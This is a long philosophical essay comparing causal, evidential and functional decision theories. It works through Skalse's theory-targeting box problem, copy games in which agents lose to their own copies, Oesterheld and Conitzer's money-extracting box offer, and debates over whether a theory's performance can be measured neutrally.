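| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT follower gets | YDT recommends | YDT follower gets |
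|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |

When XDT permits only one box, YDT recommends the other, and YDT's followers get $1,000 more than XDT's. When XDT permits either box, a follower who takes the transparent one does as well as anybody, but a follower who takes the opaque one gets nothing. XDT still fails the standard, because following it does not guarantee doing as well as YDT's followers.

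A theory may also permit an agent to leave the choice to chance. Let S be the set of probabilities with which XDT permits taking the opaque box. If XDT permits only the transparent box, S contains just 0. Otherwise XDT permits at least some chance of taking the opaque box, so that box is empty. A follower who takes it with probability p then averages

$1,000 × (1 − p)

while a YDT follower takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. A private coin helped in Death in Damascus, but it does not help here, because the contents depend on what XDT permits and not on how the coin lands. (Skalse writes at one point that if S contains 1, the opaque box holds $2,000 and a follower can safely take it. This must be a slip, since permission empties the box. The follower who does as well as anyone is the one who takes the transparent box for certain.)

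A supporter of XDT could add an instruction to handle this one problem. But that makes a new theory, XDT+, and the recipe produces another problem for XDT+, as happened with the forecaster M2.

The gap in payoffs between the two theories is a poor guide to how well XDT's followers do. If XDT requires taking the opaque box with probability 0.001, that box is empty for everyone, so XDT's followers average $999 and trail YDT's by only $1. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 but trail by $1,000.

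### Permission and prior beliefs

Form B runs one program, whereas the contents of Skalse's opaque box depend on a theory. Every program that implements XDT therefore faces the same boxes, even if its comments or its way of breaking ties differ. Skalse says that setting up the problem requires only computing what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone can use the theory. This slightly understates the task, because a follower of XDT can stop after finding one permitted act, but whoever fills the opaque box has to establish whether XDT permits choosing that box.

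It may also be unclear what the theory permits. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, CDT values the opaque box at $2,000 × q and the transparent box at $1,000, so it permits taking the opaque box whenever q is at least one half. But if the agent knows what CDT permits, neither choice is ratifiable. If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box is full and therefore has the higher value. If CDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty and the transparent box has the higher value.

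Skalse's assumption excludes theories that permit nothing in such a case, like the simple view that only ratifiable acts are permissible. It does not exclude *lexical ratificationism*, which ranks ratifiable acts above others but still permits some act when none is ratifiable. Skalse's rule would still work for a theory that permitted nothing. The opaque box would hold $2,000, but the theory would not permit its followers to take it.

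If what a theory permits depends on the agent's prior probabilities, Skalse builds the prior into the rule as well. The opaque box then holds $2,000 unless the theory permits agents with that prior to take it. Suppose the rule uses CDT and the prior of an agent that has not worked out what CDT permits and puts q at 0.7. CDT permits this agent to take only the opaque box, so the box is empty and the agent gets nothing. A second CDT agent, with q at 0.3, takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. Both agents follow CDT, so the first agent's loss depends on its prior as well as its theory.

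### Nobody has to predict the player

In Skalse's problem, someone could fill the boxes years in advance without knowing who will play or which theory the player will follow. Doubts about whether anyone could predict a person's choice well enough for Newcomb's problem therefore don't apply to it.

Joyce's defence of his two-boxer, Rachel, fails here too. An XDT follower who gets $1,000 cannot say she envies only the options of a YDT follower who gets $2,000, because both had the same $3,000 in front of them.

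Wells holds that differences in wealth tell us about rationality only if the agents had equal opportunities. In his example of a fair comparison, a coin toss puts either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice in a box, and players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who pay lose $2,000 on average and those who do not gain $1,000. Luck evens out there only in the long run, but Skalse's boxes have the same contents for every player every time. (Philosophers who use this test still dispute which problems pass it. Wells describes one in which he says EDT's followers end up poorer despite equal opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* rejects that claim and offers a different case in which CDT's followers do.)

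Passing the test does not prove that XDT gives bad advice, because Wells's argument also requires good advice to be the best explanation of the winner's wealth. That explanation is plausible for the coin toss. In Skalse's problem, YDT's followers win because the rule is about XDT, and they would lose if it were about YDT.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* compares decision theories by asking which one a policy-maker should get everyone to follow. In Newcomb's problem, changing people's theory may also change the prediction. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001. In Skalse's problem, a player's theory affects the payoff only through the box the player takes. If XDT permits only the transparent box, a policy-maker whose citizens will face these boxes should teach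 them YDT.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue, citing Skalse, that it is unrealistic to expect any theory to earn the most in every problem. Their example is a problem that rewards agents simply for using a particular theory. Like drnickbone's Discrimination, it requires checking who is playing. Skalse's problem needs no such check and is extensional, since any two players who take the same box get the same amount. Oesterheld and Conitzer's conclusion holds for both kinds of problem, but it is more surprising for Skalse's.

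### Three senses of "the same problem"

One could still deny that agents who follow XDT and YDT face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways two agents' situations can be equivalent.

- They are *physically equivalent* if the environments have the same states and acts, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents make the same observations before choosing.
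- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

The XDT and YDT followers' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but if the agents know their own theories, they may draw different conclusions from the same act. An XDT follower reasons that taking the opaque box would show that XDT permits it, and therefore that the box is empty. A YDT follower's choice reveals nothing about XDT. If she has worked out that XDT permits only the transparent box, she is certain that the opaque one holds $2,000 whichever box she takes. If only epistemic equivalence determines whether two agents face the same problem, YDT has not outperformed XDT on the same problem.

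Taken literally, this standard is far too strict, because it would rule out every comparison between agents who know that they follow different theories. Even when two such agents bet on a horse race, they disagree about the proposition "this agent follows XDT". A defender of XDT would have to count only beliefs about how the payoff varies with the act.

Even then, the difference may disappear if the XDT follower also works out that XDT permits only the transparent box. She is then as certain as the YDT follower that the opaque box holds $2,000. They can still disagree about what it would mean if she took the opaque box, but she is certain that she won't, so she gives that condition probability zero. Eve had the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem.

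The policy-maker's comparison suggests a further objection. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* allows an agent's decision theory to change its beliefs, and counts the effects of that change as part of the theory's performance. If an agent believes it would find the opaque box empty if it took it, and believes this only because it follows XDT, then on this view the result still counts against XDT.

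### What this would do to Newcomb's problem

Skalse notes that the epistemic standard would also disqualify some familiar comparisons. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent know their theories and can work out what they will do. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the EDT agent infers that box B is full with probability 0.99, and the CDT agent infers that it is full with probability 0.01. Their epistemic states differ before they choose, so by this standard they face different problems, and the EDT agent's usually winning a million dollars no longer counts against the CDT agent. They could face the same problem only if they could not predict their own acts. Skalse acknowledges that some may find this undesirable.

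In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal already puts a milder restriction on Newcomb's problem by requiring that nothing the player knows while deliberating should change how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right, given her act. He tests this on a game-show story by Viger and colleagues, in which an oracle has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box. She can infer that the oracle expects philosophy students to take both boxes and has left box B empty. Taking only box B would not make her expect a million, so Neal does not count this as a Newcomb problem. It is closer to the version with two transparent boxes.

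Neal considers fixing the story by making the contestant new to philosophy and unaware of her classmates' opinions. She could then treat her own choice as evidence of what philosophy students tend to do, and so of what the oracle predicted. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer and thinks this makes her atypical, the oracle's record with other students is weak evidence about her own case.

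Knowing one's own decision theory can have the same effect if the predictor only sorts people by theory, but it need not if the predictor simulates the player. A CDT agent who expects to take both boxes can then still think that if she took one, the simulation would probably have shown her doing so. Neal's condition holds, yet she and an EDT agent disagree about whether box B is full. Epistemic equivalence is therefore stricter than Neal's condition.

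According to Schwarz, every argument that appeals to winnings involves this disagreement about which agents face the same problem. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, groups agents by the information they have when they choose. Schwarz groups them by the relevant facts outside their control, such as what is in the boxes. Defenders of FDT must be using some other standard, since they group agents who see a full box with agents who see an empty one. Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his own grouping without begging the question, and thinks the others can't justify theirs without doing so either.

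Each way of grouping agents in Skalse's problem has a drawback. If we compare agents who face the same box contents, two-boxers beat one-boxers by $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but XDT's followers also lose in Skalse's, even when XDT is CDT. If we instead compare agents who have the same information, and count knowledge of one's own theory as information, we can excuse the losses of XDT's followers. But then EDT's defenders can't cite the winnings of agents who know that they follow EDT, which is their main argument for taking one box.

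### Could XDT and YDT both be right?

Another reply is that everyone does face the same problem, but XDT makes no mistake, because the rational act is not always the one that pays most. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is irrational even if the ticket wins. Skalse notes that this excuse does not apply directly, because the ticket buyer lacks information, while the player's information logically entails what the opaque box holds. A better defence is to compare the recommendations XDT could make. Its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. If the rule were about FDT, an FDT agent would take the transparent box for this reason.

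The YDT follower takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, and it would be strange to call that choice wrong. But if both choices are right, the rational choice in a given situation depends on which theory the agent follows. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) describes the nearest precedent, Decision Dependence. On some theories, what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do. Followers of XDT and YDT expect to act differently, so Decision Dependence might explain why they ought to act differently. But that explanation relies on a difference in their beliefs, so it repeats the epistemic reply. It also gives the wrong advice when XDT is CDT, because a CDT agent who is sure of taking the transparent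 box has reason to take the opaque one.

Both verdicts fit into a single rule. If the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's own theory, the agent takes the transparent box. Otherwise it works out the contents and takes whichever box holds more. Followers of this rule get $2,000 when the contents depend on any other theory that permits only the transparent box, and $1,000 when they depend on the rule itself. Followers of any theory can get at most $1,000 when the contents depend on that theory. The rule is consistent, but only because it treats "my theory determines the contents" as a fact about the agent's situation, which supports Skalse's suspicion.

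This defence of XDT is more convincing for programs than for people. A program that implements XDT cannot return an act that XDT forbids. However, if XDT permits only the transparent box, a person who has always followed XDT can still take the opaque one this once, and she will find $2,000 in it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a good predictor would probably have foreseen her lapse.

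## Acting unlike a copy: why tailored problems do not rank decision theories

Skalse's recipe targets a whole theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in a footnote to their paper on FDT, a simpler game that targets one agent. Somebody keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve, their CDT and EDT agents, might win.

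Fiona loses because this game is form B with her in the place of D. Yudkowsky and Soares think her loss shows nothing about FDT, because the game is unfair to her. They may be right, but that conclusion doesn't follow from their definition of fairness.

### A game that fits the definition of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory outperforms all others in all settings. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to agents she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or only to agents who follow EDT, and in either case an FDT agent would get nothing. Their claim concerns only fair problems, which they define informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Apart from the condition on beliefs, this definition is close to Yudkowsky's earlier test.

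They say FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems, and they report that they could not construct an "intuitively fair" problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They are more cautious about theories nobody has thought of yet, saying only that some general-purpose theory may match or beat every rival on fair problems if someone can formalize fairness satisfactorily.

The word "intuitively" is necessary because the copy game meets the definition as written. The players know the rules. Nobody inspects the player or asks what she would do in some other problem. The copy faces the same problem as the player, and any two players who take the same act get the same outcome.

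A stricter reading of the definition, under which the outcome may depend only on the player's behaviour and not on the copy's, would exclude problems that Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep. Their paper opens with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, in which the agent's payoff also depends on what her twin does. They would have to allow copies of whoever is playing and forbid copies of anyone else, as one LessWrong contributor had suggested for the boxes filled by simulating TDT. The copy game would then turn into form A, which every deterministic player loses.

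### One game for each theory

To compare the three theories, we make each one the target of one game. Carl's game uses a copy of Carl, Eve's a copy of Eve, and Fiona's a copy of Fiona. Every game has a left and a right button, and a player gets $0 for pressing the button that the copy pressed and $1,000 for pressing the other. All three agents are deterministic programs that press left when the buttons look equally good. We also assume that a player can work out what another agent's copy pressed, including how it broke any tie.

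In her own game, Fiona considers each output that her procedure could return. Whether it returns left or right, the copy pressed the same button and she gets $0. The buttons tie, so she presses left and gets the $0 she expected.

Eve asks what each act would be evidence of. In her own game, pressing left is conclusive evidence that her copy pressed left, and pressing right is conclusive evidence that it pressed right. Both are worth $0, so she presses left and gets nothing. (If Eve knows her own tie-breaking rule, the value of pressing right is undefined, but she still presses left if she drops that option.)

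Carl holds the copy's act fixed. Let q be his probability that it pressed left. Then

U(left) = (1 − q) × $1,000

U(right) = q × $1,000

As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards one button makes the other look better. If Carl deliberates as Joyce recommends, he settles at q = 1/2, where each button scores $500. He breaks the tie by pressing left. His copy went through the same steps, so he gets $0.

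This works only if Carl stops at the tie without asking which button his own rule favours. If he were certain that his copy had pressed left, he would press right. But his copy would have had the same belief and pressed right too, so the belief would have been false. Fiona and Eve can know exactly what their copies pressed and still press the same button, because neither sees anything to gain from the other button. If accurate beliefs include knowing what the copy pressed, then Fiona's game is a fair test of her but Carl's is not a fair test of him, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares need.

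The other six pairings are straightforward. In Carl's game, Fiona works out that the copy pressed left. Her own output makes no difference to that, so she presses right. Eve also presses right, because her choice is no evidence about something she has already worked out. In Eve's and Fiona's games, Carl is certain that the copy pressed left and presses right. (This assumes that Fiona does not regard Carl's or Eve's program as running her own procedure, a question for which FDT has no general rule.)

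| Player | Carl's game | Eve's game | Fiona's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (CDT) | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Eve (EDT) | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Fiona (FDT) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Each agent loses its own game, wins the other two and collects $2,000. An agent that checked whose copy it faced, and then followed one of the other theories, would win all three games and collect $3,000. But this switching agent would lose a game built around its own copy. With that game added, all four agents collect $3,000.

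### How much depends on breaking ties

The table changes if players know which theory the copy follows but not how it breaks ties. Every player in every game then finds the two buttons equally good and uses its own tie-breaking rule. If all three rules are to press left, every player matches the copy in every game, and all nine entries are $0.

If Fiona now breaks ties by going right while Carl and Eve still go left, she wins both of their games and collects $2,000. Carl and Eve win hers but lose to each other's copies, so they collect $1,000 each. If Carl had been the only one to go right, he would have collected the most instead. Nothing in CDT, EDT or FDT determines which agent breaks ties differently from the other two.

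Now suppose the left button pays an extra $1, whatever the copy pressed. Fiona and Eve no longer face ties in their own games, because left is worth $1 and right is worth nothing. Anyone who knows which theory they follow can infer that their copies pressed left. Carl still faces a tie in his own game, at q = 0.5005, so knowing his theory is not enough to predict what he will press.

If Eve and Fiona think Carl's copy is equally likely to press either button, they press left in his game for the extra dollar. If Carl breaks his tie to the left, they match the copy and get only $1. Over the three games, Carl then collects $2,001, and Eve and Fiona collect $1,002 each. If he breaks it to the right, he collects $2,000 and they collect $2,002 each. An agent can therefore benefit when its choice is hard to predict from its theory, but here the benefit depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

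### Why losing to one's own copy is no evidence

Even without the symmetrical table, there is a general argument that such losses don't count against a theory.

1. The construction works on any deterministic program that halts, including a careful implementation of the best possible theory.

2. The payoffs depend on the copied program's output and not on the reasons behind it. In Fiona's game, left pays $0 and right pays $1,000. The buttons would pay the same if the copy were a one-line program that always returned left, and Fiona would then press right and win.

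3. A theory is not a single program. *Decision Theories*, an introductory post on LessWrong, describes CDT as "a class of decision theories, not a specific decision theory". The same goes for FDT. Suppose a second FDT agent, who breaks ties to the right, plays Fiona's game. If she regards the copy as running her own procedure, she finds a tie and presses right. If she regards it as a different program, she works out that it pressed left, and again she presses right. Either way, an FDT agent wins the game that Fiona loses.

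4. A loss is evidence against a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is wrong than when it is right. Fiona loses to her own copy in both cases, so her loss leaves the probability that FDT is right where it was.

The third step of the argument does not apply to Skalse's boxes, because they target a theory rather than a program. The rest still applies, because one can build such boxes for any theory that always permits some act, whether or not its advice is good.

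Two-boxers may hope to excuse their losses in Newcomb's problem in the same way, by saying that it rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow this excuse when a predictor rewards agents for always taking the alphabetically first option, because "alphabetical decision theory" gives bad answers in most other problems. But the same excuse begs the question when people disagree about whether the winning theory is rational.

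A defender of FDT would also beg the question by dismissing the copy game on the grounds that it rewards irrational players. The argument above relies on the fact that Fiona's program would have lost whatever it returned, and makes no claim about whether the winners are rational. That fact doesn't hold for CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, where a program that returned "one box" would normally find the million. The argument therefore gives two-boxers no new excuse, though they can still say that the money was never available to them.

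Tailored problems can still matter to someone who has to choose a program. Suppose a fraction w of the copy games that a program will face use a copy of that same program. In the set-up of the table, it then averages

$1,000 × (1 − w)

so the program that people copy least often earns the most. If most games use copies of Fiona, the owner should install Carl or Eve. If the people who run the games notice this and start copying Carl instead, the advice reverses.

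The same difficulty affects any attempt to rank theories by running them in a simulated world full of predictors and comparing how much money each ends up with. Somebody has to decide how often each kind of problem occurs. That choice wouldn't matter if one theory did at least as well as the others in every problem, but the copy games show that no theory does.

### Comparing each theory on its own version

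Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in the game of acting differently from Fiona with Carl's result in the game of acting differently from Carl, rather than with Carl's result in Fiona's game. These results are on the diagonal of the table, where every entry is $0. The theories therefore tie, which seems right.

They admit, however, that they know of no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, and that a matching problem may not always exist. This is easy in the copy game, where one can replace the copy with a different program, but other cases are harder. The mind reader who pays only expected two-boxers disadvantages EDT and FDT agents, and reversing her rule so that she pays only expected one-boxers disadvantages CDT agents. But no rule based on choices in Newcomb's problem can disadvantage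 EDT agents alone, because EDT and FDT agents both take one box. She could instead pay only people who would smoke in the lesion case, where simple EDT agents abstain and the others smoke, but it is unclear why that would count as the matching problem.

A problem can be tailored to an agent without mentioning it. For example, the alternating sequence that defeats the majority forecaster M doesn't mention M. Finding the matching sequence for another forecaster requires knowing that this one was generated from M's forecasts, which isn't clear from the sequence alone.

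Even when the substitution is easy, the result may favor one theory. In the first of drnickbone's games, a predictor fills box B if a simulated TDT agent takes only that box, and TDT agents get $1,000 less than CDT agents. If the predictor instead simulates an agent that uses the player's own theory, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. TDT is then ahead by $999,000, whereas the same comparison produced a tie in the copy game.

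This happens because a player who faces a simulation of itself plays Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In general, comparing each agent on its own version turns a tailored problem into one where the predictor simulates whoever is playing. Copy games become form A, which everyone loses. Drnickbone's game becomes Newcomb's problem, and defenders of CDT reply, as before, that the two agents found different amounts of money in the room. The proposal removes the bias against TDT only by returning to a problem whose result people already dispute.

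### Can anyone measure success neutrally?

*Splitting Decision Theories*, an online post, describes a cycle in which somebody invents a decision theory, somebody else finds a thought experiment where its followers lose all their money, and a new theory appears that handles the thought experiment. The post proposes taking any two theories and studying all the problems in which they choose differently. Comparing how well each theory's followers achieve their goals across those problems might then give a partial ranking. For Carl and Fiona, the problems include both Carl's game, which Fiona wins, and Fiona's game, which Carl wins, so the ranking would again depend on how much weight each problem gets.

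Caspar Oesterheld's reply to the post raises a more basic difficulty. Saying that an agent failed in a thought experiment requires saying what it should have done, and that comes close to choosing a decision theory. Causal decision theorists, for example, do not accept that the two-boxer failed in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld notes that the problems that seriously test theories also tend to be ones where the right choice is not obvious.

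Another of his examples is "counterfactual mugging". A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for some money. If it lands heads, she pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent who refuses to pay fails by the standard of average winnings over both results, but an agent who pays fails by the standard of what the agent can still gain.

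Agreeing on general principles first does not avoid the problem. It seems reasonable that outcomes an agent knows to be impossible should not affect its choice, and that a good decision procedure should be *reflectively stable*, meaning that an agent who uses it would not want to replace it. Oesterheld points out that these principles conflict, and counterfactual mugging is an example. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent knows it cannot win the prize for heads, so if it follows the first principle, it refuses to pay. But before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to become one that pays, so its decision procedure is not reflectively stable.

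Oesterheld has also suggested that choosing a measure of performance is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to get from a plausible measure to a plausible theory and back. In the copy game, for example, Fiona left with $0, but how much her mistake cost her depends on how much she could have had. That amount is $1,000 if we hold the copy's act fixed, as CDT does, and $0 if we let the copy's act vary with hers, as FDT does.

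This is a strong reason to doubt that a neutral measure exists, but not proof that none does. It also doesn't rule out every comparison. When no one is predicting the agent, the three theories usually recommend the same acts, and alphabetical decision theory does badly by any of their standards.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, goes further and argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. It lists eight ways to make the question precise. One is to consider which theory's act would bring the better outcome if a miracle overrode the agent's program at the moment of choice. Two-boxing then wins in Newcomb's problem, because the miracle could make the prediction false. Another is to compare how well agents do when their actual choices match each theory's recommendations, which favours EDT. Other versions concern agents who adopt a theory, or programmers who build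 agents that use it.

The answers also differ in Fiona's game. If a miracle moves her hand to the right button after the copy has pressed left, she gains $1,000. If the miracle changes her program before anyone makes the copy, she gains nothing, because the copy runs the changed program too. If a programmer replaces her and the old copy stays in use, the replacement can win the $1,000.

The post also warns against judging theories by choices that nobody can make. Under "Floating Decision Theory," a person who has fallen off the Empire State Building should float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but that is no reason to favor the theory. Fiona's case is less extreme, since other players can press the button she leaves unpressed. But no run of her program on this description returns "right", so it is odd to count that against her program.

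One reader replied by comparing decision theory to chemistry. Before people knew about elements and molecules, they had several ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, and it might have seemed that none was best. Modern chemistry then proved far more accurate and useful than any of them, and decision theory may likewise need better concepts. Another reader doubted the comparison, because chemistry succeeded by helping people make useful materials, while most debates about decision theory have no stated goal of that kind. If the goal is to build agents that earn the most in a stated range of environments, calculation or experiment can settle the question, but a defender of CDT who thinks that rational agents sometimes end up poor is asking a different question.

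### Is the copy part of the agent?

On one view, the table compares theories that define the agent differently. CDT and EDT usually treat the agent as one physical individual, whereas FDT treats it as an algorithm that may be running in several places. Under CDT, the copy is part of Fiona's surroundings, and she chooses between a button that pays $0 and a button that pays $1,000. Under FDT, she chooses between pressing left in both places and pressing right in both places, and each pays $0. If these are different decision problems, comparing the winnings doesn't show which theory leads to better choices.

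A deliberately silly theory that treats everyone with the same genes as one agent illustrates the objection. Identical twins who follow it both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and leave with more money than two CDT agents would. This is not a good reason to count agents by their genes, because the twins do better only as a result of the theory describing them as one agent, and that description needs a separate justification.

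A supporter of FDT can reply that we can test such descriptions. Identical twins sometimes choose differently, and someone who cooperates with a twin who defects gets the worst result, whereas an exact copy of a deterministic program always makes the same choice when given the same input. This difference makes FDT's description much better than the genetic one, but it does not refute CDT. Carl agrees that his copy always presses what he presses, but he doesn't count the copy's act as something he can choose.

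On this view, the remedy is to decide what the agent is before comparing theories. Suppose everyone agrees that the agent is an algorithm. Carl then reasons causally from the algorithm's output, which affects both his own act and his copy's, so he values each button in his own game at $0, as Fiona does in hers. They may still disagree about whether to choose a plan before taking observations into account, but the copy game contains nothing to observe. If they also break ties the same way, they are the same program for the purposes of this game, and the table needs one fewer row and one fewer column.

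### Imposing a theory on a whole population

The most explicit recent attempt to measure performance comes from Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institutet. He complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, from June 2026, that philosophers often claim that one theory beats another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. His own measure is the one behind the policy-maker's comparison in Skalse's problem:

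E(U(d))

which is the average utility in the population if an intervention gave everyone theory d. An equation for each variable specifies how its causes determine it, so one can set the theory to d and calculate what follows.

Sjölander compares CDT and EDT with his own proposal, *personal decision theory* (PDT). He defines CDT so that an agent chooses the act with the best average effect in the population. A PDT agent chooses the act that it expects to be best for itself. Suppose that 60 per cent of people are better off smoking and 40 per cent are better off not smoking, and that each person gets 1 for the better act and 0 for the worse. If everyone follows CDT and knows these figures, everyone smokes and the average is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT and knows what suits them, the average is 1. (Many philosophers would regard PDT as simply CDT applied properly. Sjölander suspects that some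 authors have read CDT this way, but he finds no clear statement of it.)

He proves, under two assumptions, that PDT is the best of all theories by this measure and that CDT does at least as well as EDT. The assumptions are that the agents' beliefs are correct wherever their theory relies on them, and that the theory affects utility only through the act it leads to.

The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because a change of theory may also change the prediction. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Assume that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, and let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction. The switch gains each person x for certain and loses them z × Δ on average, so CDT does better when

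Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, this gives the threshold of 0.001 mentioned earlier. If the predictor uses only facts such as age, sex and education, which the switch doesn't change, Δ is 0 and CDT wins. If the theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT wins.

The measure is well defined, and it reduces the philosophical dispute over Newcomb's problem to a question about one number, but that number depends on when the policy-maker intervenes. Intervening after the prediction leaves the contents of the boxes fixed, as CDT assumes when comparing acts, while intervening before it can change the prediction, as FDT assumes. Someone who rejects one of these comparisons has the same reason to reject the corresponding version of the measure. Sjölander acknowledges that the right measure depends on one's perspective and does not expect everyone to accept his. He asks critics to offer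 an equally explicit alternative.

In the copy game, it matters just as much when the copy is made. If the copy of Fiona already exists when a policy-maker intervenes, giving everyone Fiona's program yields an average of $0, and giving everyone Carl's yields $1,000. In Carl's game, these averages are swapped. If the copy is made from a member of the population after the intervention, every deterministic program yields an average of $0, because the copy runs the same program as everyone else.

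There is also a copy game for PDT, in which PDT agents get $0 and the others get $1,000, even though the copy already exists and the theory affects utility only through the act. This doesn't contradict the proof that PDT is best, because the proof assumes correct beliefs, which a PDT agent can't have in this game. If it did, it would know which button pays $1,000 and press it. But its copy, with the same beliefs and the same rule, would have pressed that button too, so the button would pay $0.

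## Offers that can be declined: losses an agent could have avoided

In her own copy game, Fiona gets $0 whichever button she presses. If entry cost $1, she would work this out and keep her dollar. Carl would pay, because when his deliberation settles, he values each button at $500. He would then press the same button as his copy and win nothing. This weakness comes from how CDT values acts, and exploiting it does not require a copy of Carl. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed an offer that exploits it in any ordinary CDT agent whose choice the seller can predict a little better than chance.

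### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The buyer knows all this, and he can't make his choice unpredictable to her by flipping a coin.

| Seller predicted | In B1 | In B2 |
|---|---|---|
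| He buys B1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys B2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box he buys is empty three times in four, so buying one brings in, on average,

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining costs nothing. EDT and FDT agents therefore decline.

A CDT buyer holds yesterday's prediction fixed. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 or neither. B1 contains money with probability p0 + p2, and B2 with probability p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1,

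(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so for at least one box the probability is one half or more. The buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and values it at 75 cents. He could have foreseen before he paid that he would regret the purchase.

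None of the three options is ratifiable. A buyer sure of taking B1 would rather have B2, and a buyer sure of declining should think that both boxes are probably full. If the seller correctly predicts that he will decline, he keeps all his money but could have gained $2 by buying a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects that purchase to lose 25 cents on average, just as he would if someone else were making it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

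### Why editing the program does not help

When the boxes are filled by simulating TDT, a TDT agent could escape the problem if its code differed from the simulated code by a comment. Here the seller predicts the actual buyer, so adding a comment doesn't help. Changing how a CDT agent breaks ties doesn't help either, because if it switches from B1 to B2, the seller predicts this and leaves B2 empty.

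If the same program had returned "decline", the seller would probably have predicted that, and the program would have lost nothing. A different policy could therefore have avoided the loss, which is not true for the target of a copy game. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar distinction, in that a problem that merely rewards followers of another theory does not lead anyone to lose money voluntarily when they could decline. They also note that people may never meet Newcomb's predictor, but anyone who can predict CDT agents has a reason to seek them out and offer them the two boxes.

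### Could a causal decision theorist decline?

One reply is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, though. If she names the right box with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put an amount between

$2 and $2/(1 − 2ε)

in the other one. At 55 per cent accuracy the upper limit is $2.22. Suppose she uses $2.10. The buyer values some box at $1.05 or more, and the box he buys contains 94.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she need never be wrong.

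A buyer with a private coin would gain at least 50 cents on average by tossing it to pick a box. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better, and when the boxes look equally good, CDT also allows a fixed rule such as always taking B1. The seller can also remove the incentive to randomise by watching for a coin toss and emptying both boxes if she sees one. Tossing then loses the buyer about $1, so the CDT agent goes back to choosing a box outright.

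A causal decision theorist might instead say that the theory was never meant for such cases and should not be judged by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many will find this reply attractive, since the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

The defence that advice may change over time is harder to dismiss. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to be bound to take one box before the predictor examines the agent, but taking both boxes afterwards. This change is reasonable by causal standards, because the agent can affect the boxes' contents only before the prediction. In the case of the cancelled sale, however, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over it on Monday than on Tuesday. CDT's advice to the buyer changes between those days only because CDT treats a present choice differently from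 a future one.

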